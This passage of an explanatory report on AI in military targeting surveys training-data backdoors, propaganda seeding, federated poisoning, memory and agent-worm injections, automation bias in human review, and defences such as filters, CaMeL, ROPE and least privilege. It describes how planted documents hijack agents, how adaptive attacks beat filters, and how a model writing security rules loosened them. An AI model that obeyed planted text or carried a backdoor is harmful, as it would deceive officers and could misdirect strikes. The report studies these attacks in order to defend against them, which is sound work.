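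Poisoning 0.1 per cent of this dataset takes 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in the 2025 study. The attack still sometimes worked at 0.0005 per cent, or 500,000 tokens. Together, the studies suggest that a small amount of text can plant a backdoor, but that a reliable and useful one takes much more.

Ordinary testing would probably not have found it. Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples, and they scored as well as clean models on ability tests. The more effective poisoned documents were also hard to recognise because they stated the false rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software repair.

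This backdoor would fail on a closed military network, which would block the download. A backdoor that made an agent omit a record would need no outside connection, but Hu and colleagues did not test that. The trigger could still enter a closed network in a captured document. Armies face a related risk when they fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as their own files. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, so captured documents should be checked before they go into that set.

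### The Pravda network

Propaganda can influence a model without a trigger. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. According to a study from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* cited by ExecutiveGov, the network is a coordinated attempt to make AI models reproduce Russian disinformation. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab later found that popular chatbots cite the network's sites.

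Estimates of how often chatbots repeat the network's false claims differ widely. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots in early 2025 and reported that they did so about a third of the time. A later study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* put the figure at about 5 per cent and suggested that the problem arises mainly on subjects that few reliable sources cover. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. A headquarters often has few sources on a subject, so the lower figure is not very reassuring.

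A chatbot that cites a Pravda site has usually found it through a web search while answering. Such a citation shows that propagandists can get their articles into answers through retrieval, but not that the articles changed the model in training. Military administrators can block a website from retrieval in minutes, and a closed network has no live web search. Neither measure removes false claims that the model learned before delivery.

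### Models trained jointly by allies

Allies could give an attacker another way into the training process. In federated learning, each country trains a copy of a shared model on its own secret data and sends back only the changed parameters. A common method combines the copies as a weighted average,

*w* = Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*) *w*ₖ

where *w*ₖ is country *k*'s version of the parameters, *n*ₖ is the number of examples it used and *n* is the total. The countries then train the combined model again and repeat the process.

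*Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes four threats to such a model. A member could question it to extract another country's secrets, or use it without contributing honest data. A member could also alter its own copy of the model to cause errors about particular missions or equipment, or train it on false information. The researchers, from two South Korean universities and a defence research institute, propose exercises in which some AI models attack and others defend, with military experts reviewing the results. This is a perspective paper with no experiments, so it does not show how likely any of these attacks is to work.

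The paper calls all four threats prompt injection, but altered parameters and false training data are forms of poisoning, and an injection filter would not detect them. The attacker must also belong to the alliance or have broken into a member's systems, which is much harder than leaving a folder in a truck.

Averaging offers some protection, since one of ten equal partners contributes only a tenth of each update. This may not be enough, because Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share, although they did not test federated training. The countries also cannot easily inspect each other's data, because the arrangement is meant to keep it hidden.

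### Detecting and undoing the damage

| | Stored memory | Linked agents | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | A document that an agent reads and saves | A document, and agents that copy each other's text | Text in the training data, often long before delivery, or access to a training partner |
| How long it lasts | Until staff remove the note and its copies | Until staff clean every infected agent | Until the developer retrains the model or the army replaces it |
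| How staff might notice | A note with no known source | The same passage in several agents' messages | Strange behaviour when the trigger appears |
| How to undo it | Restore an earlier copy of the memory | Disconnect the agents and clean them together | Replace the model |

Microsoft advises users to look through their assistant's saved memories and delete any they do not recognise. This works less well for an agent that copies its own notes. Yang and colleagues tested refined attacks on memory systems, and in one system 63 per cent of the sessions that retrieved hostile material retrieved at least one later copy. Deleting the original note would have left those copies in place. If the software records the source of every note and copy, staff can remove everything that came from the folder. Otherwise they may have to restore the memory to its state before the patrol found the folder, and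 lose the genuine notes made since.

Developers may be able to detect some attacks by examining a model's internal activity. Pulipaka and colleagues trained simple classifiers on this activity to separate documents carrying a memory attack from clean ones. The best classifiers scored 0.93 to 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This requires access to the model's internals, so an army could use the method on an open-weight model but would depend on the supplier for a closed one.

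Cleaning linked agents one at a time may fail because infected neighbours can reinfect them. In the projection by Zhang and colleagues, 37 to 58 per cent of agents remained infected even when operators cleaned half the infected agents in every cycle. Running agents in a sandbox, which restricts the files and tools they can reach, stopped the worm completely in their tests. OpenClaw had this feature, but none of the public configurations the researchers examined had the necessary controls switched on.

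Replacing a backdoored model is simple in principle, but the Pentagon took more than seven months to stop using Claude. An army that keeps a second model tested and ready could switch much faster. The replacement should come from a different developer, though it may still have been trained on the same poisoned web pages.

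## Human approval as a safeguard

Contractors and the Pentagon commonly answer concerns about the attacks described so far by saying that a person makes the decision. Even if hostile text misled an assistant, they argue, an officer would see the recommendation and could reject it before anyone acted on it.

### The case for human approval

In Maven Smart System, analysts review and validate the labels that computer vision puts on objects, according to CSIS. According to Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, an officer then looks at the recommended options and either authorises the strike or forwards it for further approval. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI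 In Setting Military Targets*.

The argument for human approval is strongest for computer vision, because the analyst sees the video frame as well as the label. If the software fails to recognise a striped lorry, a person looking at the same frame can still recognise it. People also know things that no database contains, such as how easily a patrol found a folder.

An attacker therefore has to fool both the model and the reviewer. If the model makes a false recommendation with probability *q*, and the reviewer rejects a share *c* of false recommendations, the chance that one gets through is

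*q*(1 − *c*)

Suppose 2 per cent of the system's recommendations are wrong and a human reviewer rejects 90 per cent of those. Only 0.2 per cent of recommendations would then be both wrong and approved, a tenfold improvement. But the same reviewer may catch far fewer falsehoods planted by an enemy, who picks them because they look right. If planted falsehoods also affect 2 per cent of recommendations and the reviewer rejects only 20 per cent of those, 1.6 per cent get through. These figures are invented, and the Pentagon has published no real ones.

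The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026 but not published, is more cautious than the official's statement. Bloomberg reviewed the document and found a warning against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. The doctrine describes today's systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, but it also describes possible systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Monitoring would be a much weaker safeguard, because a strike would go ahead even if the reviewer was busy, whereas a strike that needs approval would not.

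### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive says in War on the Rocks that many people inside the department misread the original version as a ban on autonomous weapons.

The directive allows autonomous weapon systems, which it defines as systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Its central requirement is that the design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. Judgment could mean approving each target or deciding when and where to activate a weapon that selects its own targets,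 but the directive does not require a person to approve every strike.

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and again before fielding. Some defensive weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that protect a crewed ship from incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. In 2019, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to go through the review.

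Semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, are also exempt from the senior review. Software may find, identify and prioritise possible targets, provided that the operator keeps control of the final choice. An officer who picks a target from an assistant's list would satisfy this definition even if the target was listed because of a forged document, since the definition depends only on who makes the choice.

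Other parts of the directive deal with deception. Weapons must be tested realistically against "adaptive adversaries" who take countermeasures, and relevant staff must be able to audit the weapons' data sources. The definition of a failure includes spoofing and decoys. If a planted document led to a strike on the wrong building, that would probably count as a failure that the designers should have made unlikely.

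However, the directive covers only weapon systems and explicitly excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not apply to the brigade's camera drone and probably does not apply to its assistant. A targeting platform that recommends strikes is harder to classify. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. This makes sense for security, because an enemy who can change the target list can misdirect a strike without tampering with the missile.

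These details come from the January 2023 text, and some may be out of date. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. A Senate committee has also proposed a bill that would require human judgment, ways for operators to supervise and stop a system, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The bill had not become law by mid-November and will expire if Congress does not finish it by 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

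### When the evidence comes from the same context

Suppose the captured schedule places an enemy column in a warehouse near the bridge for the day. The assistant gives the officer a summary, a few supporting quotations and three ways to strike the warehouse. The officer reads all of it carefully and finds that the quotations support the summary and the options fit the quotations. This consistency is weak evidence that the column will be there, because the assistant produced everything from the same context, part of which the enemy wrote.

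Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the problem exact. Let *H* be the claim that the column is in the warehouse and *E* the evidence that the officer sees. Then

odds of *H* after seeing *E* = odds before × P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*)

If a hijacked assistant would produce the same convincing page whether or not the column was there, the page has a likelihood ratio of 1. Reading it should not change the officer's odds that the column is there, no matter how long the officer spends on it.

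Now suppose the officer opens the original radar record, which is independent of the assistant and shows no vehicles. If the radar misses a real column 10 per cent of the time and correctly shows an empty road 90 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. An officer who began with even odds should now think there is a 10 per cent chance that the column is there, a bigger change than any amount of reading the assistant's page could justify.

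The record must reach the officer by a route that hostile text cannot influence. If the model chooses which links to display, a hijacked model can leave out the radar record. Ordinary software should therefore create the links from its own log of what it retrieved, including records that the assistant did not mention. The officer should also be able to search the database without the assistant, in case the software never retrieved the radar record.

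A radar track or the brigade's own patrol report is a more useful original to check than the captured schedule, because the enemy wrote the schedule. Targeting experts have suggested that software could compare targets with public sites such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review, according to NDTV. This might have helped in Minab, where an outdated record listed a school as a target. Vision of Humanity reports that the school had an active website and was visible on Google Maps at the time. An enemy could add a fake school to a public map to protect a depot, but if the flag only prompts a closer look, the fake would take up some of the reviewer's time without deciding whether the depot is struck.

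Checking original records takes time even without such tricks. At two minutes each, five records take ten minutes per target, or longer if a linguist has to read a paper in its original language. That is manageable for one warehouse, but 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours.

### Seconds per target

A day has 86,400 seconds. Taking the opening day of the Iran war as 1,000 targets, a single team reviewing them one after another would have had

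86,400 / 1,000 ≈ 86 seconds

for each. If *m* teams share the work equally, each target gets *m* times as long.

| Teams working at once | Time per target | Original records a team could check, at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 0 |
| 10 | 14.4 minutes | 7 |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 36 |

The number of reviewers is not public, so nobody outside the military can say which row is closest. The total also counts strikes by when they happened, which may be long after staff reviewed the targets. Staff had probably examined many fixed sites, such as air bases, before the war began, and could have spent days on each. However, an early approval can become outdated if the use of a targeted building changes.

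The first day was also unusually busy. Central Command counted more than 13,000 targets by 9 April, the 41st day of the war. That averages about 317 a day, which would give a single team working around the clock about four and a half minutes per target.

Checking 1,000 targets in a day for ten minutes each would take seven teams working around the clock, or 105 people with three shifts and five people per team. The US military could easily provide that many, so the pace of the strikes does not prove that reviews were hasty. At that pace, however, the quality of review depends on how many people the military assigns to it, and AI systems are attractive partly because they need fewer staff.

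In the Scarlet Dragon exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to an assessment quoted by CSIS. The Iraq cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US history.

Much of the saving must come from work that no one will miss, such as collecting information. Drew Cukor said that his own staff spent only 3 per cent of their time on analysis before Maven. If the same was true of the 2003 cell, its analysis amounted to the work of 60 people. A cell of 20 would have only a third of that human analysis time, even if software did all the collecting. This suggests that the software also took over some of the analysis, although Cukor's figure was a rough description of a different staff. The published result concerns output and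 does not show how either cell would have coped with planted records.

The army has since set a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, according to Vision of Humanity. Twenty people doing nothing else could give each decision 72 seconds of one person's attention. The site suggests that the US has reached this goal, citing a statement by the head of Central Command that processes which once took hours or days now take seconds. His statement does not establish that, because a fast process may still run only a few times an hour, and a tactical decision need not be a strike.

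Human review can become cursory under pressure, according to an Israeli intelligence officer who used Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officer told the publications +972 and Local Call that each target got about 20 seconds, which operators used to check that the target was male. The officer felt that a human added nothing except "a stamp of approval". The testimony is anonymous, the Israeli military disputed it, and Lavender was not a chat assistant. The check described could catch one kind of error, but it could not show whether the man was a militant.

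### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Psychologists have studied it since the 1990s, mostly with pilots and students, and their results give some idea of how large *c* might be.

Linda Skitka and colleagues published an experiment in 1999 in which 80 students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulator. Half had an automated aid that was very reliable but sometimes failed to report an event. Students with the aid noticed the events it missed 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for the same events among students without it. This is worrying for intelligence summaries, because an enemy who makes an assistant leave out a genuine report is relying on the reader not to notice the omission.

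In a related experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, telling some professional airline pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference to their errors. But pilots who already felt personally accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer mistakes. The Pentagon's revised doctrine holds commanders responsible for strikes whatever automated tool they use, but on this evidence, that may not make anyone check more carefully.

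In 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues published the test that comes closest to a military decision. Several hundred students and online volunteers played drone operators. They saw a quick series of pictures marked as friend or enemy, then had to remember how one of them had been marked and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave its opinion, which was in fact random, and they could change their answer. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their decision in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

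The participants gave their first answers without the machine's input, so asking reviewers to form their own view before they see the recommendation may not be enough. A safer rule would treat disagreement with the machine as a reason to open another record. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because the task was hard to do from memory and it is sensible to consult a second opinion when unsure. An officer with the original picture on screen would be better able to judge the recommendation. But random advice is a crude form of manipulation, and a competent enemy would tailor false information to what the officer already expected.

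Experience with AI seems to help people judge its advice, but the improvement is uneven. In 2024 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore leave soldiers more trusting of AI than no course would. The participants were members of the public, so the result may not transfer to career analysts.

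Training works better if it includes the system's failures. In a 2008 study by Elin Bahner and colleagues, 24 people used a diagnostic aid to run a simulated process plant. Those who had seen the aid make mistakes during training later checked more of its advice, although the training did not completely stop them from checking too little. An army could do the same by planting false documents in exercises and showing staff afterwards which ones they approved. The study's sample was very small, but the method is cheap and fits how armies already train.

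During the 2003 Iraq war, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the system's software. Those operators were professionals, so inattentive student participants are unlikely to be the only explanation for the laboratory results. None of the experiments tested serving targeting staff using a language model that an opponent was trying to manipulate, which is the situation in which human approval would have to work as a safeguard.

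### Compared with staff who have no AI

Defenders of AI targeting can fairly point out that people also make mistakes without it. In 1943, British intelligence left false letters on a corpse for German agents to find. The German high command believed the letters and moved forces to Greece before the Allies landed in Sicily.

Ordinary review can also fail for the same reason as approval of an AI summary. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence staff gave the wrong location for their intended target, a Yugoslav arms agency. Officials checked the target against several databases, but these still listed the embassy at its old address, so checks that looked separate shared the same error. AI might improve on ordinary review. The Pentagon's doctrine suggests that it could quickly compare data from several platforms to corroborate a report. Few human staffs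 have time to do this for every target.

An AI-assisted staff can have a lower error rate and still make more errors. For example, an unaided staff that strikes 100 targets a day and gets 2 per cent wrong hits two wrong targets, while an AI-assisted staff that strikes 1,000 and gets 1 per cent wrong hits ten. CSIS credits Maven with a tenfold increase in strikes, so the error rate would have to fall to a tenth of its previous level just to keep the number of mistakes constant. A commander might still prefer the faster staff if it ended the war sooner, but that would not show that human approval catches the errors.

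A controlled exercise could settle much of the dispute. Organisers would randomly assign experienced targeting staff to work without AI, with an assistant's summaries, or with summaries plus links and enough time to open them. Each group would review real and false targets whose status the organisers knew. An opposing team would plant false records and hidden instructions, adapting its methods to each group because a trick that fools an assistant may not fool an analyst. The organisers would count the false targets each group approved and the real ones it rejected, since a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise score perfectly. They would run the exercise once with equal time per target and once with realistic staffing, because AI-assisted teams are usually smaller.

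Such an exercise would need about 200 false targets in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the rate of false approvals from 20 to 10 per cent. In practice it would need somewhat more, because decisions by the same reviewer tend to be similar.

Records from real operations could supplement the exercise if the military kept them. The Senate committee's bill would create a central record of system failures and near misses. Even basic monitoring is currently uncertain. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that Congress's audit office surveyed ten officials on ten of the Pentagon's AI projects, and three did not know whether their projects would be continuously monitored after deployment. To estimate *c*, the military would have to log every recommendation that a reviewer rejected and later check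 the approved recommendations to find the false ones.

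## Defences that limit what hostile content can do

Reviewers would have fewer false recommendations to catch if hostile text influenced the assistant less often, or did less harm when it did. To reduce its influence, developers train models to ignore instructions in documents, and they also mark the documents as data and filter out suspicious text. To limit the harm, they design the surrounding software on the assumption that some hostile text will still influence the model.

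### Ranking the sources of instructions

A model can be trained to prioritise instructions according to their source. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes the order OpenAI uses, from highest priority to lowest: the model's provider, the application's developer, the user, and the results of tool calls. In the brigade, the officer is the user and the captured folder arrives as a tool result.

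The rule goes through the sources in that order. Let *B*₀ be all possible responses, and *C*ᵢ the responses that satisfy the instructions of source *i*. Then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if some response is in both sets, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise

The model should therefore follow an instruction only if it can do so without breaking a more important one. If the developer has forbidden flights across the river, the model should ignore an order in the folder to make one. But an order to add the brigade's observation posts to a summary may not conflict with any more important instruction, and a model that applied the formula literally would obey it. To prevent this, the developer has to give the model a standing instruction to take no orders from retrieved documents.

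During training, a second model wrote conflicting instructions, tried them on the model being trained and revised them. Ordinary code graded the responses, because a model can learn to exploit the mistakes of an AI judge. The share of attacks that GPT-5-Mini resisted when people adapted their methods rose from 63.8 to 88.2 per cent, but roughly one attack in eight still worked.

Other defences leave the model unchanged. Spotlighting puts markers in the text to show which parts to trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data. A filter is a separate, usually small, model that reads incoming text and blocks anything resembling an injection.

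### Attackers who adapt

Developers usually test such defences on a fixed collection of known attacks, but a real attacker can change the text until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt in this way. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original tests, but the adaptive attackers beat most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69 per cent, and human contestants, as a group, succeeded in all.

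*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker much less help. The attack program received only a success or failure result for each attempt and had six rounds to improve the attack. Success rates were lower, but still well above those for fixed attacks.

| Defence | Type | Fixed attacks | Adapted attacks | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marking | as low as 1% | over 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
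| Meta-SecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 28.0% | Ma and colleagues |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% | Ma and colleagues |
| Protect AI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% | Ma and colleagues |

The three filter results come from agents running GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, adapted attacks got past PIGuard only 4.6 per cent of the time, so a filter's score depends partly on which model the agent runs.

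The attackers in both studies knew more than the brigade's enemy would. Nasr and colleagues let theirs see a filter's confidence score for each verdict. An enemy who leaves a folder in a truck gets almost no feedback, but can download several of these filters and practise on them first. The brigade's risk probably lies between the two columns, nearer the right one if the enemy has prepared well. Filters still stop unsophisticated attacks, such as a soldier copying a well-known trick from the internet.

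Filters also hinder agents when nobody is attacking. PIGuard and Protect AI removed harmless text that agents needed, which cut the number of ordinary tasks the agents completed by a quarter to a half. Those were office tasks, and the loss could be greater in an intelligence section, where many documents contain genuine orders.

Vague requests made attacks easier. Adapted attacks succeeded against PIGuard 54.2 per cent of the time when the user left the choice of action to a document, and 17.3 per cent when the request specified everything. An agent told to do whatever a document requires has no clear way to recognise a planted task. Precise orders are therefore a simple defence, but they conflict with the Pentagon's wish to let commanders state the effect they want and leave the details to software.

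Training has improved since 2025. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, found a flaw in the method behind Meta-SecAlign, which discouraged the model from straying far from its original responses to injected text, even though the original model was easy to fool. During training, however, researchers add the hostile text themselves and still have the clean version. They can therefore aim for

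*p*\*(*y* | injected input) = *p*₀(*y* | clean input)

where *p*₀ is the original model's probability of giving answer *y*, and *p*\* is the probability for an ideal model, which answers as if the hostile text were not there. The researchers also trained on much stronger attacks. Even with 800 attempts per task, attackers succeeded in only 8.8 per cent of tasks against the resulting model, compared with 78.8 per cent for Meta-SecAlign. The model's ordinary abilities did not noticeably suffer.

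This is a large improvement, but it depends on two assumptions that may fail in war. The surrounding software must already have labelled each input as trusted or untrusted, and the main tests assume that the attacker cannot read the model's parameters, which an enemy could do after capturing a drone with the model on board.

### A planner that never reads the enemy's text

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an assistant into two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues developed the idea into CaMeL in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works, and the brigade can serve as an example.

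Suppose the officer asks the assistant to count the vehicles that have crossed the bridge since dawn, and to send a drone if there are more than ten. The planning model receives this request and a list of tools, but no reports. It writes a short program:

```
reports = search_reports("vehicles crossing bridge 14 since dawn")
count = read(reports, "How many vehicles crossed?", whole_number)
if count > 10:
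    send_drone(place="bridge 14", job="observe")
```

Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program line by line. It fetches the reports, including the captured schedule, and passes them to the reading model. That model has no tools, and in this plan it can return only a whole number. The interpreter stores the number as `count` and prepares the drone's task if it is greater than ten. The planning model never receives the reports, so text in them cannot change the plan.

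This separation alone would not protect the values in the plan. If the reading model had to find an address in a report, for instance, an enemy could make it return a different address. CaMeL therefore gives every value a tag that records where it came from and who may read it. A value calculated from others inherits all their sources:

sources(*f*(*x*, *y*)) = sources(*x*) ∪ sources(*y*)

Before each tool call, a short piece of code called a policy checks the tool, the values and their tags, then allows or refuses the call. One of the brigade's policies might require a drone's destination to come from the officer or the staff's own map. Another might stop the assistant from sending a partner anything that the partner is not allowed to read.

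### What happens at the bridge

The folder may contain a planted order to send the drone to the crossroads. Even if the model that reads the folder follows this order, it cannot task a drone, and the interpreter will accept only a number from it. The only destination in the plan is the one the officer named. The planted text can still corrupt the number, perhaps by making the model return zero so that no drone takes off.

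The forged schedule causes a different problem, because the design works as intended and the drone still goes to the wrong place. The schedule lists forty vehicles, and the reading model correctly returns 40. The officer authorised the tool, the place and the job, so the interpreter sends the drone to bridge 14 while the enemy crosses at the ford.

| What the enemy plants | What the reading model returns | Result |
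|---|---|---|
| An order to fly to the crossroads | A number, possibly wrong | No flight to the crossroads |
| An order to ignore a genuine patrol report | 0 | No drone, although vehicles crossed |
| A schedule listing forty vehicles | 40 | An authorised flight to the wrong place |
| A false map reference, in a plan that takes the destination from a report | The false reference | The policy refuses the flight |

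The policy in the last case would also refuse a genuine map reference from a captured order, because both have the same source.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this problem "branch steering", in which false information leads the software down a path that the plan already allows. They studied agents that operate a computer through its screen. A web agent with a standard step for closing cookie notices, for example, might click on an advertisement that imitates one. They tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code, and asking a second model to confirm what the first had seen, but also devised an attack on each check. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a system that restricts such agents further, but leaves open how the system could check the meaning of free text.

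The interpreter could treat `count` as a source of everything inside the "if" block, and the policy could then refuse any flight that a captured document had helped to trigger. This would stop the forged schedule from triggering a flight, but also prevent the assistant from acting on genuine captured orders. A better plan would compare the count from the documents with one from the radar and alert the officer if they differ. As with sensor cross-checks, this helps only if the enemy has not deceived the radar too.

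### The cost in completed tasks

With CaMeL, a model completed 77 per cent of tasks on AgentDojo, a widely used test of agents doing jobs such as banking and travel booking, compared with 84 per cent without it. The model also used about 2.8 times as many tokens with CaMeL, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). No injection attack of the kinds CaMeL covers succeeded.

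Later tests found larger losses in usefulness. CaMeL was the most effective overall of the ten defences in AutoDojo, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Foerster and colleagues' version of CaMeL for computer screens kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. On *AgentDyn* (2026), a test with less predictable tasks, several other defences also lost much more of their usefulness than on AgentDojo.

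The losses are greatest when an agent has to read something before it can know its next step. Much intelligence work is like this. For example, an analyst reads a report, notices a name and searches for it. A planner that cannot see the report has to foresee every possible lead. The design suits the officer's question about the bridge but fits poorly with the Pentagon's plan for agents that continuously scan intelligence and suggest what to do.

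*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent read any content and choose its own steps instead of following a fixed plan, but software checks certain values before any action that changes something or sends data out. For each task, a separate model that reads only trusted input, mainly the user's request, decides which sources may supply those values. For example, a payment might have to go to an account that the user named. Ordinary code enforces these rules, so rewording a prompt injection does not help the attacker.

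On AgentDyn's tasks, attacks against ROPE succeeded 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of the time across four models. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 36.7 per cent of tasks with ROPE and 46.7 per cent without a defence. Across all its tests, ROPE blocked an action in 96 of the ordinary tasks that failed. In 83 of those, the correct value appeared only in text that an attacker could have written. For example, one user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, but ROPE blocked the payment because the account number was on the bill itself. ROPE would block an officer's request for a drone to watch "the place named in the captured order" for the same reason.

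Fixed attacks succeeded 51 times across the ROPE study, and in 23 of those cases the harm was entirely in the agent's reply to the user. A defence that checks only the agent's actions cannot prevent this. The equivalent in the brigade is a false vehicle count on the officer's screen. In another 21 cases, the agent sent harmful content to a recipient the user had legitimately chosen.

Someone or something also has to write the rules. When Ma and colleagues used a cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash, to write ROPE's rules, it loosened 67 of them, and attacks succeeded 5.8 per cent of the time. Forbidding any loosening cut the rate to zero, but with the cheaper models the agent then completed at most 18.3 per cent of tasks. People also have to list each tool's sensitive values in advance. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left ROPE out of one comparison because it would have needed these lists for 349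 simulated environments. A headquarters is only one environment, but the Army's new command network combines dozens of applications, and someone would have to update the list whenever an application changed.

CaMeLoT, which researchers at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment helped to develop, checks CaMeL's plan before any of it runs. Software converts the plan into a map of all its possible paths and tests them against rules about order. A military rule might be

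A[¬send_drone U radar_checked]

Under this rule, no drone may take off on any path through the plan until the radar check has taken place. If a path breaks the rule, the software describes the failure to the planning model, which tries to repair the plan. The software can therefore catch a missing check before the drone is in the air. It cannot show that the radar data will be correct, and its simplified treatment of loops may cause it to reject some safe plans.

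Most of these designs have been tested only against fixed attacks, as Narisetty and colleagues warn, and filters once looked strong in such tests too. AutoDojo has begun to fill this gap. These designs still warrant more confidence than filters did, because persuasive wording has no effect on a fixed rule. However, an attacker can still look for a harmful action that the rule permits, as in the bridge example.

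### Fewer permissions, fewer exits and better logs

Least privilege means giving software only the permissions its current job requires. Progent applies this to each task by using a model to turn the user's request into a list of permitted actions. Ordinary code then enforces the list. When Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with a small open model, it cut the success rate of attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent. An attack they adapted to Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6 per cent of the time. However, they tried only one such attack, and AutoDojo's stronger search reached 7.7 per cent with GPT-4o-mini.

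The timing of restrictions also matters. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses proof-checking software to study when an agent can leak secrets. It compares the agent with an imaginary copy that follows the same plan but never obeys planted text. The paper defines an agent as secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that the copy would not also reveal.

He proves that this holds if, when the agent first reads untrusted text, the software permanently removes every tool that an injection could use. If the brigade's assistant could still message a partner after opening the captured folder, planted text could make it send secrets before the software removed that tool. Once the tool is removed, the session cannot send legitimate messages either. An officer could send them from a new session, provided that it did not inherit the old one's context.

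Dongol also compares two kinds of approval. If a user approves the use of a tool, an injection can use up that approval by sending a different message before the planned one goes out. If the user approves the exact message, the injection can send only that message. The proofs cover only leaks, but the same reasoning applies to hijacked actions such as a diverted drone. An officer should approve "drone 3 to bridge 14, 09:20 to 11:00" instead of "launch drone".

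Ordinary security failures can undo much of this work. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports on six months in which the company's red team, whose job is to attack AI systems and find their weaknesses, examined a range of agents. The same four problems kept recurring:

- People who should not have had access to an agent could use it.
- The agent's tools could run any code.
- Nothing limited its outgoing network connections.
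- It could read passwords and access keys.

Developers had most often relied on a system prompt telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model as a judge. The testers reliably defeated both. NVIDIA recommends controls that the model cannot change: permissions no wider than the user's, a short list of allowed connections with all others blocked, and access keys that expire after the task. The testers had an easier job than the brigade's enemy would, because they could talk to the agents directly and the enemy cannot. But the Army's 2025 memo described a similar failure of access control in its new command network, so military software can also contain ordinary mistakes.

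Blocking outgoing connections works well against an injection that tries to send data to an unknown server, but it does not protect the channels that a headquarters must keep open. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent may send email, an injection can make it hide secrets in a plausible message. The brigade would therefore also need to check the contents of each message, using tags or classification labels.

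Logs help when prevention fails. For each answer, the software should record the passages in the model's context, their sources, every tool call and every refusal in a log that the assistant cannot alter. If the staff later found a forgery, they could list every answer it had influenced, though this would not undo the loss of the drone.

In May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published guidance on AI agents with the National Security Agency and partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain (CISA, 2026). TinyFish quotes the guidance's advice to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". By that standard, an AI assistant could have more freedom with a camera drone, which can usually be recalled, than with a missile.

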